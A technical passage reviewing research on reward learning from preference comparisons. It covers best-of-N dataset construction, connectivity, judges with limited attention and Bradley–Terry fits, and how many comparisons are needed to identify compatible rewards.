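Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this analysis to a common way of building datasets. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the winner. The loser can come from several places:

- In best-versus-random data, it is a random one of the other N − 1 responses.
- In best-versus-worst data, it is the worst of the N responses.
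- In best-versus-independent data, it is a new response from the same language model.
- In best-versus-worst-independent data, it is the worst of a separate set of N responses.

Developers use the first two methods. The independent versions serve mainly for analysis, because their winners and losers fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Let F(y) be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that are strictly worse. If the judge never errs and there are no ties, y is the best of N with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Dividing this by the probability that the model writes y and taking the logarithm gives the best-versus-independent reward. When every response is rare, this reward is close to (N − 1) · log F(y) plus a constant. For best-versus-worst-independent data, it is close to (N − 1) · log(F(y)/(1 − F(y))). Reward gaps therefore grow linearly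 with N. The table applies these approximations to responses at different quality percentiles.

| Percentiles compared | Best vs. independent, N = 2 | Best vs. independent, N = 16 | Best vs. worst (independent), N = 2 | Best vs. worst (independent), N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th and 50th | 1.6 | 24 | 2.2 | 33 |
| 50th and 90th | 0.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 33 |
| 90th and 99th | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 36 |

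These rewards rank responses correctly, but the size of each reward depends only on the response's percentile. The learned gap between the 90th-percentile response and the median one is the same whether the former is barely better or far better. This matters if developers train a language model on the rewards.

The researchers suggest using this dependence to widen the gaps that matter most. For a safety dataset, they recommend generating many mediocre responses that rank between harmful and acceptable ones. The position of these responses matters as well as their number. In each of the first two rows of the table, 40% of responses lie between the two percentiles, but the best-versus-independent gap is nearly three times as large in the first row as in the second.

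In best-versus-random and best-versus-worst data, the winner is always better than the loser, so the answers never contradict each other and a best fit exists only if something limits the rewards. With such a limit, the fitted rewards provably approach those of the independent versions as N grows. The bound on the difference shrinks as 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random data and exponentially for best-versus-worst data.

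### How connectivity changes with N

Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in N for best-versus-independent data. Only their lower bound shrinks exponentially, however, and their upper bound contains a term that does not depend on N. Their formulas give the following values for a language model that writes three different responses equally often:

| N | Best vs. random | Best vs. worst |
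|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.014 |

As N grows, nearly every comparison in best-versus-random data includes the best response, but every other response still appears as a loser. Connectivity therefore levels off at half its starting value, as it would for any number of equally likely responses. With best-versus-worst data, the middle response almost disappears, and connectivity shrinks exponentially.

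Larger N also has the drawback of increasing the constant factor 1/c_B in the accuracy bound. The bound assumes that the candidates include the target reward, whose range grows with N, and 1/c_B grows exponentially with that range. At N = 8, best-versus-independent rewards at the 10th and 90th percentiles differ by about 15, so 1/c_B is at least 4.8 million.

### Choosing N

The recommended N is large when preference labels are scarce, and small when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main cost.

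In the synthetic task, larger N gave better accuracy when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 did at least as well as larger N, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. In a more realistic test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the responses and Skywork V2 judged them. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2 but required twice as many generated responses. Smaller N caught up in this test as the dataset grew but never overtook larger N. Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random pairs in small datasets and about equally well in large ones.

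Whether the advice for scarce labels holds depends on how people find the best response. A knockout tournament among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons. The paper's upper bound of about log₂ N is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, compared with 8,192 for the dataset with N = 2. A large N saves human effort when someone can pick the best of many images at a glance, but probably not when they must read long answers two at a time.

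The same paper tests the advice about which responses to generate by making responses in certain bands of quality more or less common, using 512 pairs per dataset and N = 4. For safety, accuracy rose with more low-scoring responses and fell with more high-scoring ones, as predicted. For school mathematics, accuracy rose when middle-scoring responses became rarer, which fits less well with the advice to generate many nearly correct solutions. The researchers explain that the model's answers were already strong, so its middle-scoring responses were about as good as the correct answers in the test.

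### Judges who miss differences

The best-of-N analysis assumes a judge who always finds the best response. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies judges who may overlook important differences. The log-odds of preferring y to y' are

η + β · (R(y) − R(y')),

where R is the reward the judge would assign after careful thought. The attention multiplier β measures how much of the difference the judge notices, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first response. Both can vary between pairs.

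A 55% preference could mean a reward gap of 0.2 with β = 1, or a gap of 4 with β = 0.05. With more labels, we could estimate the 55% more precisely, but we could not tell which explanation is correct. The second case is dangerous if one response contains a serious but well-hidden flaw, because the reward model would assign the two responses nearly equal rewards.

Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. With a gap of 4 and β = 0.05, any method needs at least 82 labels to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error, even when β is known. With β = 1, a single label is wrong only 1.8% of the time.

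Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The judge usually picks the better response in every pair, but if all three pairs are equally common, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it beats C so often. Without the comparisons between A and C, the fit would rank all three correctly. Better connectivity can therefore make the ranking worse when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

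Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena. Cycles, which no set of rewards can represent, accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The effect is small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could also cause it.

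Response times might help to separate small gaps from low attention. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. A choice alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference between the bars, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Anyone who looked carefully could see these differences between the bars, though, whereas someone comparing essays might overlook a subtle error and answer quickly.

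### Rewards that fit the same answers

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, ask how many comparisons are needed to find the compatible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with a judge's preferences. Their agent acts for H steps, with S states and A actions, and the judge compares trajectories by their total reward. Many rewards are compatible even when the judge never errs, because doubling every reward, for example, changes none of that judge's answers.

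The table gives their worst-case minimums for 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, which means 50 state–action pairs at each step.

| Judge's answers | Formula | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, questions fixed in advance | H · SA · (SA − 1)/2 | 24,500 |
| No errors, questions chosen one by one | Order of H · SA · log₂(SA) | About 5,600, up to a constant |
| Exact preference probabilities | H · (SA − 1) | 980 |

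Choosing questions one by one lets the learner sort the pairs instead of comparing them all. Exact probabilities help even more because they reveal the sizes of the gaps, so 49 comparisons are enough to link all 50 pairs at each step. With an error-free judge, leaving out a single necessary comparison can cause an error as large as the whole reward range, because the learner can no longer tell which of two outcomes is better, and in the worst case one of them has all the reward.

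For noisy Bradley–Terry answers, Drago and colleagues recommend comparing each state–action pair with the next one in order of reward. Their bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/V², where V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among these comparisons and p is the preference probability. If the most lopsided comparison has p = 0.99, the bound is about 640 times as large as when every comparison is nearly even. Because the reward order is unknown at first, their algorithm starts with all possible comparisons and gradually drops the more lopsided ones. It also assumes that the learner can construct any trajectory for comparison.

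This recommendation serves a different goal from the advice to seek large margins and high connectivity, which is why the two seem to contradict each other. A chain of 50 equally common comparisons has a connectivity of only 0.004, compared with 2.04 if every pair is equally common. A large gap makes two outcomes easy to rank, but its size is hard to measure. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1.2 for a gap of 5 and 0.20 for a gap of 0.1.

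Even for measuring gaps, a chain takes fewer comparisons only when the gap is large. Suppose B lies halfway between A and C. If A and C are 2 points apart, measuring their gap through B takes about twice as many comparisons as measuring it directly. If they are 10 points apart, going through B takes about 1/37 as many. The two methods need the same number of comparisons when the gap is about 3.3 points.
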